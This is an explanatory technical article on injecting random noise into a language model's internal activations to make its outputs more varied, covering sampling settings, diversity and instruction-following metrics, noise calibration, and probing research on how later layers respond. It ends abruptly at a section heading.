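# Adding noise to a language model's internal activations to vary its output, and what this does to instruction and constraint following

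## How a model writes, and how variety and compliance are measured

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. Models tuned to act as assistants tend to repeat themselves, so fifty requests for a children's story can produce fifty stories with much the same plot. The common remedy is to make each pick more random. A newer method leaves the picking step unchanged and adds small random vectors to the numbers inside the model while it writes. Both methods can make the output more varied but also less likely to follow the instructions, and someone who wants fifty different stories usually wants all fifty to follow them. Judging such a method therefore requires measuring both variety and compliance, and both measurements have quirks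 that affect how far a reader can trust the results.

### From prompt to next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar blocks. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding, and the model begins by looking up the embedding of each token in the text.

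The vector then goes through the blocks in order. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a contribution from it and adds the contribution back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for inspecting and altering model internals, write the step through block *l* like this, leaving out some rescaling:

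$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector *x* the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's embedding plus everything the earlier blocks have added. The stream does no processing itself. Blocks use it to pass information to one another, and whatever one block writes stays there unless a later block removes it. Elhage and colleagues analysed toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, but large models also add each block's output to the stream because this is part of the design.

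After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

A model generates text in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass or a few, which is called prefill. It then starts decoding, which takes one pass through all the blocks for each new token, and each chosen token becomes the next input.

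A store of intermediate results called the key-value cache links prefill and decoding. For every token, each attention layer computes a key and a value. The current token also has a query, and the better it matches an earlier token's key, the more that token's value contributes to the current residual stream. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the model keeps them in the cache instead of computing them again. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how serving systems manage the cache, describes how prefill writes the prompt's entries, and how every decoding step attends to all the stored entries and appends one new key and value per layer.

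During decoding, the model accesses the prompt only through the cache. The cache stores a requirement such as "no more than sixty words" as vectors that stay fixed once prefill ends. It also stores vectors for the answer's own tokens, so anything unusual in how the model processed the tenth token remains available at the eleventh and every later token.

### Sampling settings

The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one and so gives almost the same answer every time. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, with each piece's length proportional to its token's probability. The usual sampling settings change the pieces before the dart is thrown.

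Temperature, *T*, divides every raw score *z* before the softmax. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, gives the standard formula:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a story has reached "The girl found a", and only three words can come next, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
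| key | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 52.6% |
| kitten | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| comet | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 17.3% |

At a temperature of 1, the odds of "key" against "comet" are about 7 to 1. They rise to 55 to 1 at 0.5 and fall to 3 to 1 at 1.8, but the ranking stays the same at every temperature. Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026) used 1.8 as the high-temperature setting for comparison in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, an experiment with short Arabic stories for early reading tests.

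A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, and a higher temperature raises their combined probability. If that probability is 1% per step, a story of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong token. People therefore usually pair a high temperature with truncation, which removes the unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, typically 0.9 to 0.95.

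In the example, top-k with *k* = 2 removes "comet" at every temperature. Top-p with *p* = 0.9 removes it at a temperature of 1, where "key" and "kitten" together reach 91%. At 1.8 they reach only 83%, so "comet" stays in (if temperature is applied before top-p, as it usually is). *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, justifies top-p by its ability to vary the number of words it keeps, because a fixed *k* keeps nonsensical words when one word is nearly certain and removes good ones when many words would fit. This flexibility also makes top-p less effective at removing unlikely words when the temperature is high.

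Temperature, top-k and top-p all operate on the final scores. They can make a low-ranked token more likely to be chosen or rule it out, but they don't change the computation that ranked it.

### Why the answers repeat

Mode collapse occurs when a model's output concentrates on a few familiar answers although many others would be just as good. It differs from generation collapse, in which output degenerates into repetition or incoherence. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees. Asked to pick any word at all, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In the 20 categories for which Parikh also had US undergraduates' first answers, the most common answer made up an average of 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models'.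 The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is large.

The cause lies mostly in the training that follows a model's initial training on raw text. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, then train it further on preferences or rewards. Parikh followed open models through these stages and found that they moved most towards the common answers during fine-tuning on example answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of replies matching the panel's favourite rose from 23% to 54% at that stage and barely changed afterwards. Some of that rise is just the model learning to answer questions at all. Fine-tuning also seems to have strengthened an existing preference, since the raw model, given the panel's leading candidates, already ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories.

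Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, conclude that changes made while a model is writing cannot alone restore any variety lost in training. But they tested this only by stopping reasoning models from reasoning before the answer, which did not restore the variety of the answers. We can learn little from this about noise, or about prompts written to draw out different ideas.

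### Measuring variety

Output diversity can mean different wording or different content, and the two can move in opposite directions.

A common measure of variety in wording is Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Texygen*, a toolkit for testing text generators. BLEU is an older score that counts how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set of outputs against all the others, then averages the scores. High Self-BLEU means low diversity, so Khalid and colleagues report one minus the average, with each story measured against the 49 others from the same condition. Self-BLEU compares only wording, so two stories with the same plot in different words count as different.

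Measures of meaning use a separate model to turn each whole text into a single vector, also called an embedding, though here it represents a text rather than a token. Texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Embedding distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of texts. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it in *PRISM*, a study of models trained to respond to noise.

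The Vendi score works from the same similarities but expresses the result as a count. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where an "effective number of species" describes how varied a population is. For *n* texts, put the similarity of every pair into an *n*-by-*n* table *K*, with 1 on the diagonal. Divide by *n* and compute the eigenvalues λ, numbers that describe how the table's weight spreads over independent directions. They are never negative and always sum to 1, so they behave like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

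$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. With four stories the arithmetic is short.

| Four stories | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two equal clusters, unrelated to each other | ½, ½, 0, 0 | log 2 | 2 |
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | log 4 | 4 |

Unequal clusters land in between. Three identical stories and one unrelated one have eigenvalues of ¾ and ¼, and score about 1.75.

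Karouzos and colleagues found that tuning can make a model's wording more varied and its meaning less varied, so the two should be measured separately. They drew 16 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model before and after its tuning. On creative-writing prompts, the Vendi score, used here to measure variety of meaning, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge preferred the tuned model's stories to the untuned model's more than 97% of the time, so the loss of variety in meaning came with a large gain in quality. The Vendi score does not measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a measure that does.

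Answers to the same prompt never have a similarity of zero in practice, so the absolute numbers are hard to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and also resemble one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the study's baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. When they compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, because the answers shared a topic and a format. Some excess repetition remained against this stricter baseline, but much less.

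If every pair of stories has a similarity of 0.7, four stories with four different ideas have a Vendi score of about 2.2, and fifty stories with fifty different ideas score just under 6. A score of 6 for fifty stories therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the set contains six ideas, and the score would change with a different embedding model. Comparisons are much more reliable between sets of the same size, generated from the same prompt and scored with the same embedding model.

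### Measuring compliance

Instruction following is the broad ability to do what a prompt asks. Constraint adherence is a narrower measure of how many of the prompt's separate, checkable requirements an answer meets. A short program can check some requirements, such as a word limit. Others need a judge, who may be a person but is now more often another language model. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) give "write with a funny tone" as an example of a request whose standard is too unclear for a program to check, and they warn that a model acting as judge makes its own errors.

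Khalid and colleagues use both methods on their stories. A program checks that each story has no more than 60 words, contains exactly one proper noun and stays in the present tense. They use a GPT-5.3 model to judge whether the story has a beginning, a dilemma and a resolution, includes both a boy and a girl, avoids stereotypes, and uses vocabulary that suits local children. The programmed checks also differ in reliability. Counting words is trivial, but proper nouns are harder to identify because Arabic has no capital letters to mark them.

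IFEval, a benchmark built by Zhou and colleagues, checks answers with code instead of judges. Its 541 prompts carry instructions of 25 types, such as using at least a given number of words, avoiding commas, answering in JSON or ending with a given phrase. Strict scoring checks the answer unchanged. Loose scoring also accepts an answer that passes once its first line, its last line or its bold and italic markers are removed. This avoids failing an answer only because it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that breaks an instruction. IFEval reports accuracy per instruction and per prompt, where a prompt counts only if the answer meets every instruction in it. In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of instructions under strict scoring but met every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts.

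That gap grows with the number of requirements. If a model meets each of seven constraints, as in the Arabic stories, 95% of the time and independently of the rest, the chance that a story meets all seven is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%. If some intervention lowers each rate to 93%, the chance falls to about 60%. The average number of broken constraints per story, the measure Khalid and colleagues report, would rise only from 0.35 to 0.49, but about one more story in ten would break at least one constraint.

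The assumption that failures are independent is convenient but probably wrong. If each constraint is met 95% of the time, the share of stories that meet every constraint could be anywhere from 65%, if no two failures occur in the same story, to 95%, if they always occur together. Results from IFEval suggest that failures cluster. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made ten closely related versions of each prompt, with new phrasings, altered limits or an added request, and counted a success only when a model passed all ten. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original benchmark. At that rate, ten independent attempts would all succeed 66% of the time, but GPT-5 passed all ten versions about 78% of the time. Clustering matters to anyone who has to discard every faulty story, because an average count of violations doesn't show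 whether they are spread across many stories or concentrated in a few.

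## How the noise is added: place, size and timing

An early public version of the method is Deep Random Micro-Glitch Sampling (DRµGS), code for LLaMA and Mistral models that its developer put on GitHub in January 2024. The developer objected to the usual practice of using a lot of compute to predict the next token and then letting a crude random number generator make the final choice. DRµGS randomly changes vectors inside the network's blocks, which changes the prediction, and then takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding can then produce a different text on every run.

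Ordinary sampling is also equivalent to adding noise and then making a greedy choice. If the software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each token, adds it to that token's raw score and takes the highest total, it picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. But this noise is added after the last block has finished. The developer argues for adding noise earlier because later layers can then correct it, or at least take account of it. Nothing corrects an unlucky draw from the final scores, and the model has to continue from whatever token was picked.

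DRµGS can add noise to five targets, which are the hidden state (the residual-stream vector that enters a layer) and the queries, keys, values and outputs of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a block). It rotates the chosen vector by a random angle, up to a maximum the user sets, which changes the vector's direction but not its length. The developer advises staying at or below about 0.1 radian (5.7 degrees), but says the safe limit depends on the target and the layer. Rotating a vector by a small angle moves its tip by roughly that angle in radians times the vector's length, so 0.1 radian is a relative dose of about 10%. Users can also restrict the noise to a band of layers. The developer's example centres the band 40% of the way up the stack and extends it 10% to either side, which is roughly blocks 10 to 16 in a 32-block model.

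The developer's evidence is a set of graphs for one unfinished text, a rap battle between William Rowan Hamilton and Lord Kelvin in which the most likely next word was "energy". The graphs show how far the vectors at each layer strayed from their undisturbed values. Noise in the early layers soon faded, while noise in the middle layers caused large jumps in divergence at the output. The most likely word changed but mostly stayed reasonable, even at 0.7 radians (40 degrees). Because the evidence comes from a single prompt judged by eye, with no measure of variety or compliance, it does little more than make the idea plausible.

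### Four places to add it

Khalid and colleagues add a vector instead of rotating one. The noise vector ε has as many entries as the activation, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Their four methods put ε into the model at different points. Below, *x*⁰ is the token's embedding, *x*ˡ is the residual stream entering block *l*, and *p* is a number that rises as attention becomes more concentrated.

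| Method | Label in the study | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding noise | Embed | x⁰ becomes x⁰ + ε |
| Attention-output noise | Attn | x^mid = xˡ + attention(xˡ) + ε |
| Attention-scaled noise | AENI | x^mid = xˡ + attention(xˡ) + p·ε |
| Residual-stream noise | L-Res | xˡ⁺¹ = x^mid + feedforward(x^mid) + ε |

Embedding noise is added once per token, before the first block. The other three kinds are added at every block, with a new ε each time.

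Khalid and colleagues call their second method "attention-logit noise", but they add the noise after the output projection, the matrix that combines the results of all the heads into one vector for the residual stream. The name is misleading because attention logits are the query-key match scores before a softmax turns them into weights. Noise on those scores would change which tokens the model draws on, but the weights would still sum to 1 and the result would still be an average of the tokens' actual value vectors. Noise added after the output projection can push the result outside the range of what attention could have produced.

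The formulas also show that attention-output noise and residual-stream noise are closely related. Adding ε to the attention output just before it joins the residual stream is the same as adding ε to the stream just after, unless the design normalises the attention output again before adding it. Residual-stream noise after one block and attention-output noise in the next block therefore enter the same stream, separated only by one attention step. Khalid and colleagues nevertheless got far more failures from attention-output noise, so either that attention step matters a great deal or their implementations of the two kinds of noise differ in some other way, such as the effective dose.

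Their explanation is that residual-stream noise is added after a block has finished its computation, when the representation is well formed. This is not very convincing, because the next block takes the noisy vector as its input. Only the noise added after the last block is not processed by another block. It passes through just the final normalisation and the output matrix before the token scores are produced, so it acts much like extra randomness in sampling.

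Scaling noise by attention requires a measure of how concentrated the attention is. Entropy, which also underlies the Vendi score, can be used for this. For a head that attends to *n* tokens, the entropy *H* of the attention weights is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and log *n* when it is spread evenly. A simple score is *p* = 1 − *H*/log *n*, which rises as attention becomes more concentrated and is zero when attention is even. Khalid and colleagues add more noise when attention has narrowed to a few tokens, because they expect formulaic text to follow, and want little or no noise when attention is diffuse.

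Attention can also be concentrated because many models direct a large share of it to the first token whatever the text is about, a pattern known as an attention sink. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern to varying degrees in large open models. It was weaker or absent in those whose design gives attention another way to scale down its output. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that in LLaMA2-7B, most attention from the third layer onwards goes to the starting token and the first full stop or line break.

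Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first of 100 tokens, the sink, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99. The score above is then 0.83, while a head that divides its attention equally among five relevant tokens scores 0.65. An entropy score that includes the sink would therefore lead to more noise in the first case, although nothing in that attention pattern suggests a formulaic continuation. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights would reduce the first score to zero.

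### Leaving the prompt clean

Khalid and colleagues add noise only while the model writes the answer, not during prefill. The model never recomputes the prompt's cache entries, so if noise were added during prefill, a single unlucky noise sample on the tokens that state a word limit would distort that requirement for the whole story.

If no noise is added during prefill, the cached keys and values for the instructions are the same as in an ordinary run, but noise during decoding can still affect how the model uses them. At each decoding step, the current token's query is computed from a noisy residual stream, which can change how well it matches the clean keys and therefore how much weight a requirement receives. The damage varies from step to step, so a model writing a story can attend too little to the word limit at the twentieth token and still take it into account at the fortieth.

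Clean prefill also leaves the probabilities for the first answer token undisturbed, because the model computes them at the last position of the prompt. Noise begins when the model processes that first token to choose the second. Under greedy decoding, all fifty stories would therefore open with the same token, and any variety in the opening token has to come from ordinary sampling.

The noise can stay at the same strength throughout the answer or decay, for instance along a cosine curve. Either way, noise added to an early answer token changes what the cache stores for that token.

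### Setting the size

A given amount of noise matters more to a short vector than to a long one. The reason is a step that simplified block equations omit: before each part of a block uses the residual stream, it normalises it. In the common version, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. For a vector *x* with *d* coordinates,

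$$\text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}}$$

where ‖*x*‖ is the vector's length, or norm. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, point out that a block's computation consequently depends on the direction of the stream far more than on its scale. Doubling the whole vector changes almost nothing in what the next block computes. Turning it does, and how far a given ε turns it depends on the relative dose.

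Khalid and colleagues tie the noise to the size of each model's own activations:

$$\sigma = 0.175 \times \text{median over layers of } \text{rms}(x^{l})$$

This allows the same setting to be used across models. One model's activations may be ten times larger than another's, so a fixed σ would overwhelm the smaller activations or have almost no effect on the larger ones. The researchers used a factor of 0.175 for every model and noise method, and left testing other values to future work.

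For residual-stream noise the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model without noise and record the RMS of the activations at the output of each block.
2. Take the median of these values and multiply it by 0.175 to get σ.
3. Process the prompt without noise, which fills the cache with clean keys and values.
4. Choose the first answer token from the resulting probabilities.
5. Feed the chosen token into the model. After each block, draw a new ε with standard deviation σ and add it to the block's output before the next block uses it.
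6. Turn the final vector into probabilities and choose the next token, either by ordinary sampling or by taking the likeliest.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the answer is complete.

The method needs no training and hardly any extra computation, since drawing a few thousand random numbers per block takes far less computation than running the block itself. It requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface.

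### What a dose of 0.175 amounts to

In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and whose activations have an RMS of 1, the norm of an activation is the RMS times the square root of the width, or 64. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.175 per coordinate, so its norm is about 0.175 × 64, or 11.2. The relative dose is the ratio of the noise norm to the activation norm. Both norms grow with the square root of the width, so the dose is 0.175 in a model of any size whose activations have an RMS of 1.

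In so many dimensions, the norm of ε varies by only about 1% from draw to draw. Its direction is random but nearly perpendicular to the activation, because the cosine of the angle between them is typically within about 1/64 of zero. Adding ε therefore lengthens the activation by about 1.5%, from 64 to 65, and rotates it by about 10 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.175. This rotation happens after every block and is somewhat larger than the 5.7 degrees that DRµGS's developer gave as a rough ceiling.

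How these pushes combine depends on what the blocks do with them. The simplest assumption is that nothing happens: each ε stays in the stream unchanged, and the model's own contributions are the same as without noise. Thirty pushes in the same direction would then add up to 5.25 times the norm of the activation, which would bury it. Independent pushes partly cancel. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the general rule: the expected squared norms of independent random vectors add up, so the total grows with the square root of their number. Thirty blocks give

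$$0.175 \times \sqrt{30} \approx 0.96$$

By the end of the stack, the accumulated noise would be nearly as large as the activation and would turn the vector about 44 degrees from its undisturbed direction. Rotating the hidden state by 0.1 radian in each of seven blocks, the number of blocks in the DRµGS example, would add up to about 0.26 radian (15 degrees) under the same assumption.

A total of 0.96 is a large disturbance, and a model that still writes usable stories under it presumably limits its effect somehow. But the figure is a reference point rather than an estimate, because real blocks respond to a changed input. They may cancel part of the noise, pass it on or amplify it, and we can't determine which from the arithmetic.

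### One σ for every block

The calibration takes the median over layers and uses the same σ everywhere. Two consequences follow, both inferred from the formula and from measurements on other models rather than found by Khalid and colleagues.

The noise is proportionally larger in blocks with small activations. The 10-degree turn applies only where the RMS equals the median, and the residual stream usually grows with depth. A 2023 forum post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured an average increase of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, which compounds to roughly eightfold over its 48 blocks. The post's favoured explanation is that normalisation makes an existing feature hard to cancel but easy to outweigh with a slightly larger one. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) also found growth, but the amount varied a lot between models.

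If the RMS rises by a constant factor per block and the median falls in the middle of that rise, the growth figures correspond to these doses.

| Model | Growth of the norm with depth | Relative dose where activations are smallest | Relative dose where they are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | 36% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | 37% | 8% |
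| GPT2-XL | about 8 times | 50% | 6% |

In a model like Qwen3-8B-Base, the noise would rotate the residual stream by about 20 degrees near the first layer and by less than 5 degrees near the last. Because the stream grows as it passes through the layers, the noise already added also becomes a smaller share of it. The final activation would be about 2.1 times the median size, so thirty uncorrected additions of noise would total 0.46 of the final activation's size instead of 0.96.

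This imbalance may happen to help, because the noise is strongest relative to the activations in the early blocks, where the most blocks remain to correct it, and weakest in the last ones. Setting a separate σ for each block, at 0.175 times that block's own RMS, would equalise the relative noise, and comparing the two settings would show whether the imbalance matters. It could matter most for embedding noise, because embeddings come before all of this growth. If the same σ applies there, the relative noise could exceed anything in the table, and a poor result might reflect the amount of noise as much as where it was added.

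The other consequence is that a few very large coordinates can inflate the RMS, because squaring gives large values disproportionate weight. Language models do have such coordinates. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found a largest value of 2,622 and a median magnitude of 0.2. With 4,096 coordinates, that value alone gives its token an RMS of at least 41. Taking the median over layers does not prevent this, because these values appear in the second layer and stay nearly constant until the thirtieth.

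Such extremes occur at only a few tokens, mainly the first, so their influence depends on how the calibration averages over tokens. For example, if one token in a 200-token prompt has an RMS of 41 and the rest have 0.3, averaging the tokens' separate RMS values gives 0.5 and a σ of about 0.09. Taking a single RMS over the coordinates of all the tokens gives 2.9 and a σ of about 0.5, more than twice the typical coordinate. Two programmers could therefore both describe their method as "0.175 times the RMS" while one adds almost six times as much noise as the other. Calibrating only on answer tokens would largely avoid the problem, unless the answer contains an extreme token.

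Averaging over tokens does not help with coordinates that are large at most token positions. *LLM.int8()* (2022), a paper on running models at lower numerical precision, reported that in sufficiently large models outlier coordinates affect every layer and about 75% of token positions. Qiu and colleagues call these coordinates residual sinks. In their account, the large values mainly rescale the other coordinates, because they raise the RMS and normalisation divides the whole vector by it. The learned weights then shrink the outliers themselves. In one example, an outlier's weight is 0.006, while the average weight is about 1.

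Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 200 and all the others have a magnitude of 1. The large coordinate raises the RMS from 1 to 3.3, and so raises σ from 0.175 to 0.57. The noise still rotates the whole vector by 10 degrees. But the learned weight shrinks the large coordinate so much that it contributes almost nothing to the next block's input. Among the coordinates the block does use, the noise is 57% of the signal, which is a rotation of 30 degrees.

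The same noise setting can be mild in one model and severe in another, depending on how each model's large activation values are distributed. Measuring both the activation and the noise after normalisation and the learned weights have been applied would give a noise level closer to what the next block receives. Without this measurement, differences between two models at a setting of 0.175 may partly reflect different effective noise levels.

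## What later layers do with the noise: evidence from probing experiments

The amount of noise added to a model can be calculated in advance, but how much of it reaches the output has to be measured. A probing experiment usually runs a model twice on the same text, changes an activation in one run, and compares the two runs in later layers. Researchers designed most of these experiments to help interpret or compress models, not to vary their output, but the results still show how blocks respond to small errors in their input vectors.

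### Plateaus and stable regions

In July 2024 Heimersheim and Mendel reported in a forum post, *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, that small changes to an activation in GPT-2 had little effect on the later layers. This appears as a flat stretch, called the activation plateau, on a graph of effect against size of change. They also reported that moving an activation towards another real activation had more effect than moving it in a random direction. According to a note from that September, this second result is less certain because a poorly chosen baseline may explain much of it.

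Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what happens beyond the flat stretch. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word and recorded the residual stream at that word after the first layer. They then replaced the first prompt's vector with each of 50 blends, running from the first vector to the second. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second ended in "in" instead of "very". The output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The model's preference between the two most likely next words, "quiet" and "a", flipped in much the same way. When the last words were close in meaning, such as "mist" and "dust", the output changed gradually.

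Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions. Small changes to an activation barely affect the output unless they cross a region's boundary, where the output changes abruptly. Untrained models showed no such jumps, and the jumps grew sharper with more training and in larger models, up to the 7 billion parameters they tested. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

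### Why some directions matter more

Random noise points in no particular direction, so its effect depends on whether later layers respond equally to every direction. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a model represents concepts, or features, as directions in the residual stream, and that it has many more features than the stream has dimensions. The directions then overlap slightly, so each active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of others. A model that computes with such features needs to suppress these weak signals while still responding to the features that are active. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this kind of error correction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

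They rotated an activation *a* by an angle α towards a chosen direction *d*, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to *a*, and kept its length the same:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,d$$

They usually did this at layer 2, at the last token of 30 short fragments of web text, and measured how far the stream had moved at the second-to-last layer. They chose a long gap because Shinkle and Heimersheim's *Activation plateaus* (2025) had found that plateaus are clearer when more layers lie in between. They counted the plateau as broken at the angle where the response reaches half its maximum for that direction, or half the smaller maximum when comparing two directions. Smaller rotations can therefore still have some effect.

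Most of the candidate features were contrastive directions. For gender, the researchers averaged the difference in activations across at least 30 matched pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In their Gemma-2-9B example, rotating activations towards the wealth or gender direction disturbed the later layers more than rotating them equally far in a random direction.

The main test compares two directions with a mixture of both. Suppose that each direction alone breaks the plateau at the same angle. If later layers respond only to the overall size of a push, an even mixture breaks it at that angle too. If they respond to each feature separately, the mixture has to go further, because only 71% of the push lies along each direction. An exponent *p* measures where a model falls between these cases. For an even mixture, the formula that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted implies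 that the push, measured as the sine of the angle, must be larger by a factor of

$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

This factor is 1 when *p* is 2 and approaches 1.41 as *p* grows without limit.

| Directions | Median *p* | Extra push an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Learned by a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a few parts | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Found by searching for a large downstream effect | 2.16 | 2.6% |
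| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The result for contrastive directions held in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. An extra 5% is small, but a random noise vector mixes far more than two directions. Extrapolating the same formula to an even mixture of 1,000 features suggests the push would have to be about 57% larger than along one feature, though the experiment covered only pairs. In a toy network with known features, a random push had to be about 40% larger than a push along a single feature to break the plateau. Random noise therefore probably disrupts later layers less than deliberate steering of the same size.

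Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could have causes other than error correction. Training may have made the model more robust in general, or ordinary activations may lie on a thin surface, with later layers moving perturbed activations back onto it. The explanation matters for interpretability, but a user who adds noise mainly needs to know how wide the plateau is.

### Noise that grows and noise that shrinks

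Plateau experiments compare the first layers with the last ones. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, tracked a disturbance through every layer in between. They study pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights and so introduces small errors into its activations. To imitate these errors, they added Gaussian noise to one layer's output at a relative dose of 0.01. At each later layer they measured the relative drift, which is the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed activation vectors divided by the length of the undisturbed vector.

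In LLaMA-2-7B, noise added at early layers generally grew as it passed through later layers, while noise added at middle and late layers generally shrank. Layers a few positions apart could still behave quite differently, so depth was not the only factor. Other models showed the same overall pattern, but its strength varied. When Jing and colleagues reduced the noise to 0.0001, the drift grew for every injection layer they report.

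Jing and colleagues propose that this happens because a network responds differently to tiny and larger disturbances. For a tiny disturbance, each layer acts almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix, and a chain of such matrices can amplify the noise a little at every step. A larger disturbance changes how the layer operates by altering the scale factor in the normalisation, shifting the attention weights, and pushing some units into ranges where they stop responding. They think these effects draw the activation back towards the states that training produced.

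These measurements leave some doubt about whether later layers reduce the noise. The residual stream usually grows with depth, which would lower relative drift and turn the vector back towards its undisturbed direction even if later layers left the noise untouched. Jing and colleagues state that the absolute size of the disturbance usually falls too, but their curves show relative drift and angle.

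The contrast with the smaller dose seems to answer this objection, since the stream grows just as much in those runs and the drift still rises, but that dose may be too small to test. Jing and colleagues ran their pruning experiments in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds each number by up to about 0.05%. If they ran the probes the same way, the rounding error can be five times as large as noise of 0.01%. Any two runs that differed at all would then round differently in each layer, and the drift would grow from any starting point. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between the two behaviours rules out numerical artefacts, but the transition would also be smooth if larger noise gradually exceeded a constant background of rounding error. Repeating the probe in 32-bit arithmetic and plotting absolute distances would settle both points.

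The growth from every layer at the smallest dose is compatible with the plateaus, where small changes have little effect, because the two experiments use different baselines. Jing and colleagues compare the noise with its own starting size, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare the response with the largest one a direction can cause. A disturbance of 0.0001 that grows tenfold is still only 0.001, which would look flat on a plateau graph. Even at a dose of 0.01, the initial rotation is only 0.6 degrees. A plateau shows that later layers respond much less to small changes than to large ones, not that they shrink the small ones. Jing and colleagues found that later layers mostly do not shrink noise added in early layers.

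The results still suggest different shapes for the response. Between doses of 0.0001 and 0.01, the share of the noise that survives falls as the noise gets larger. At the edge of a plateau, the response grows faster than the perturbation. Both can be true if the surviving share first falls and then rises. Moderate noise would then be safest just before the point where it becomes disruptive. Testing this would require a sweep over the whole range in one model, using a single measure and adding noise at several depths.

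### Returning to the usual path

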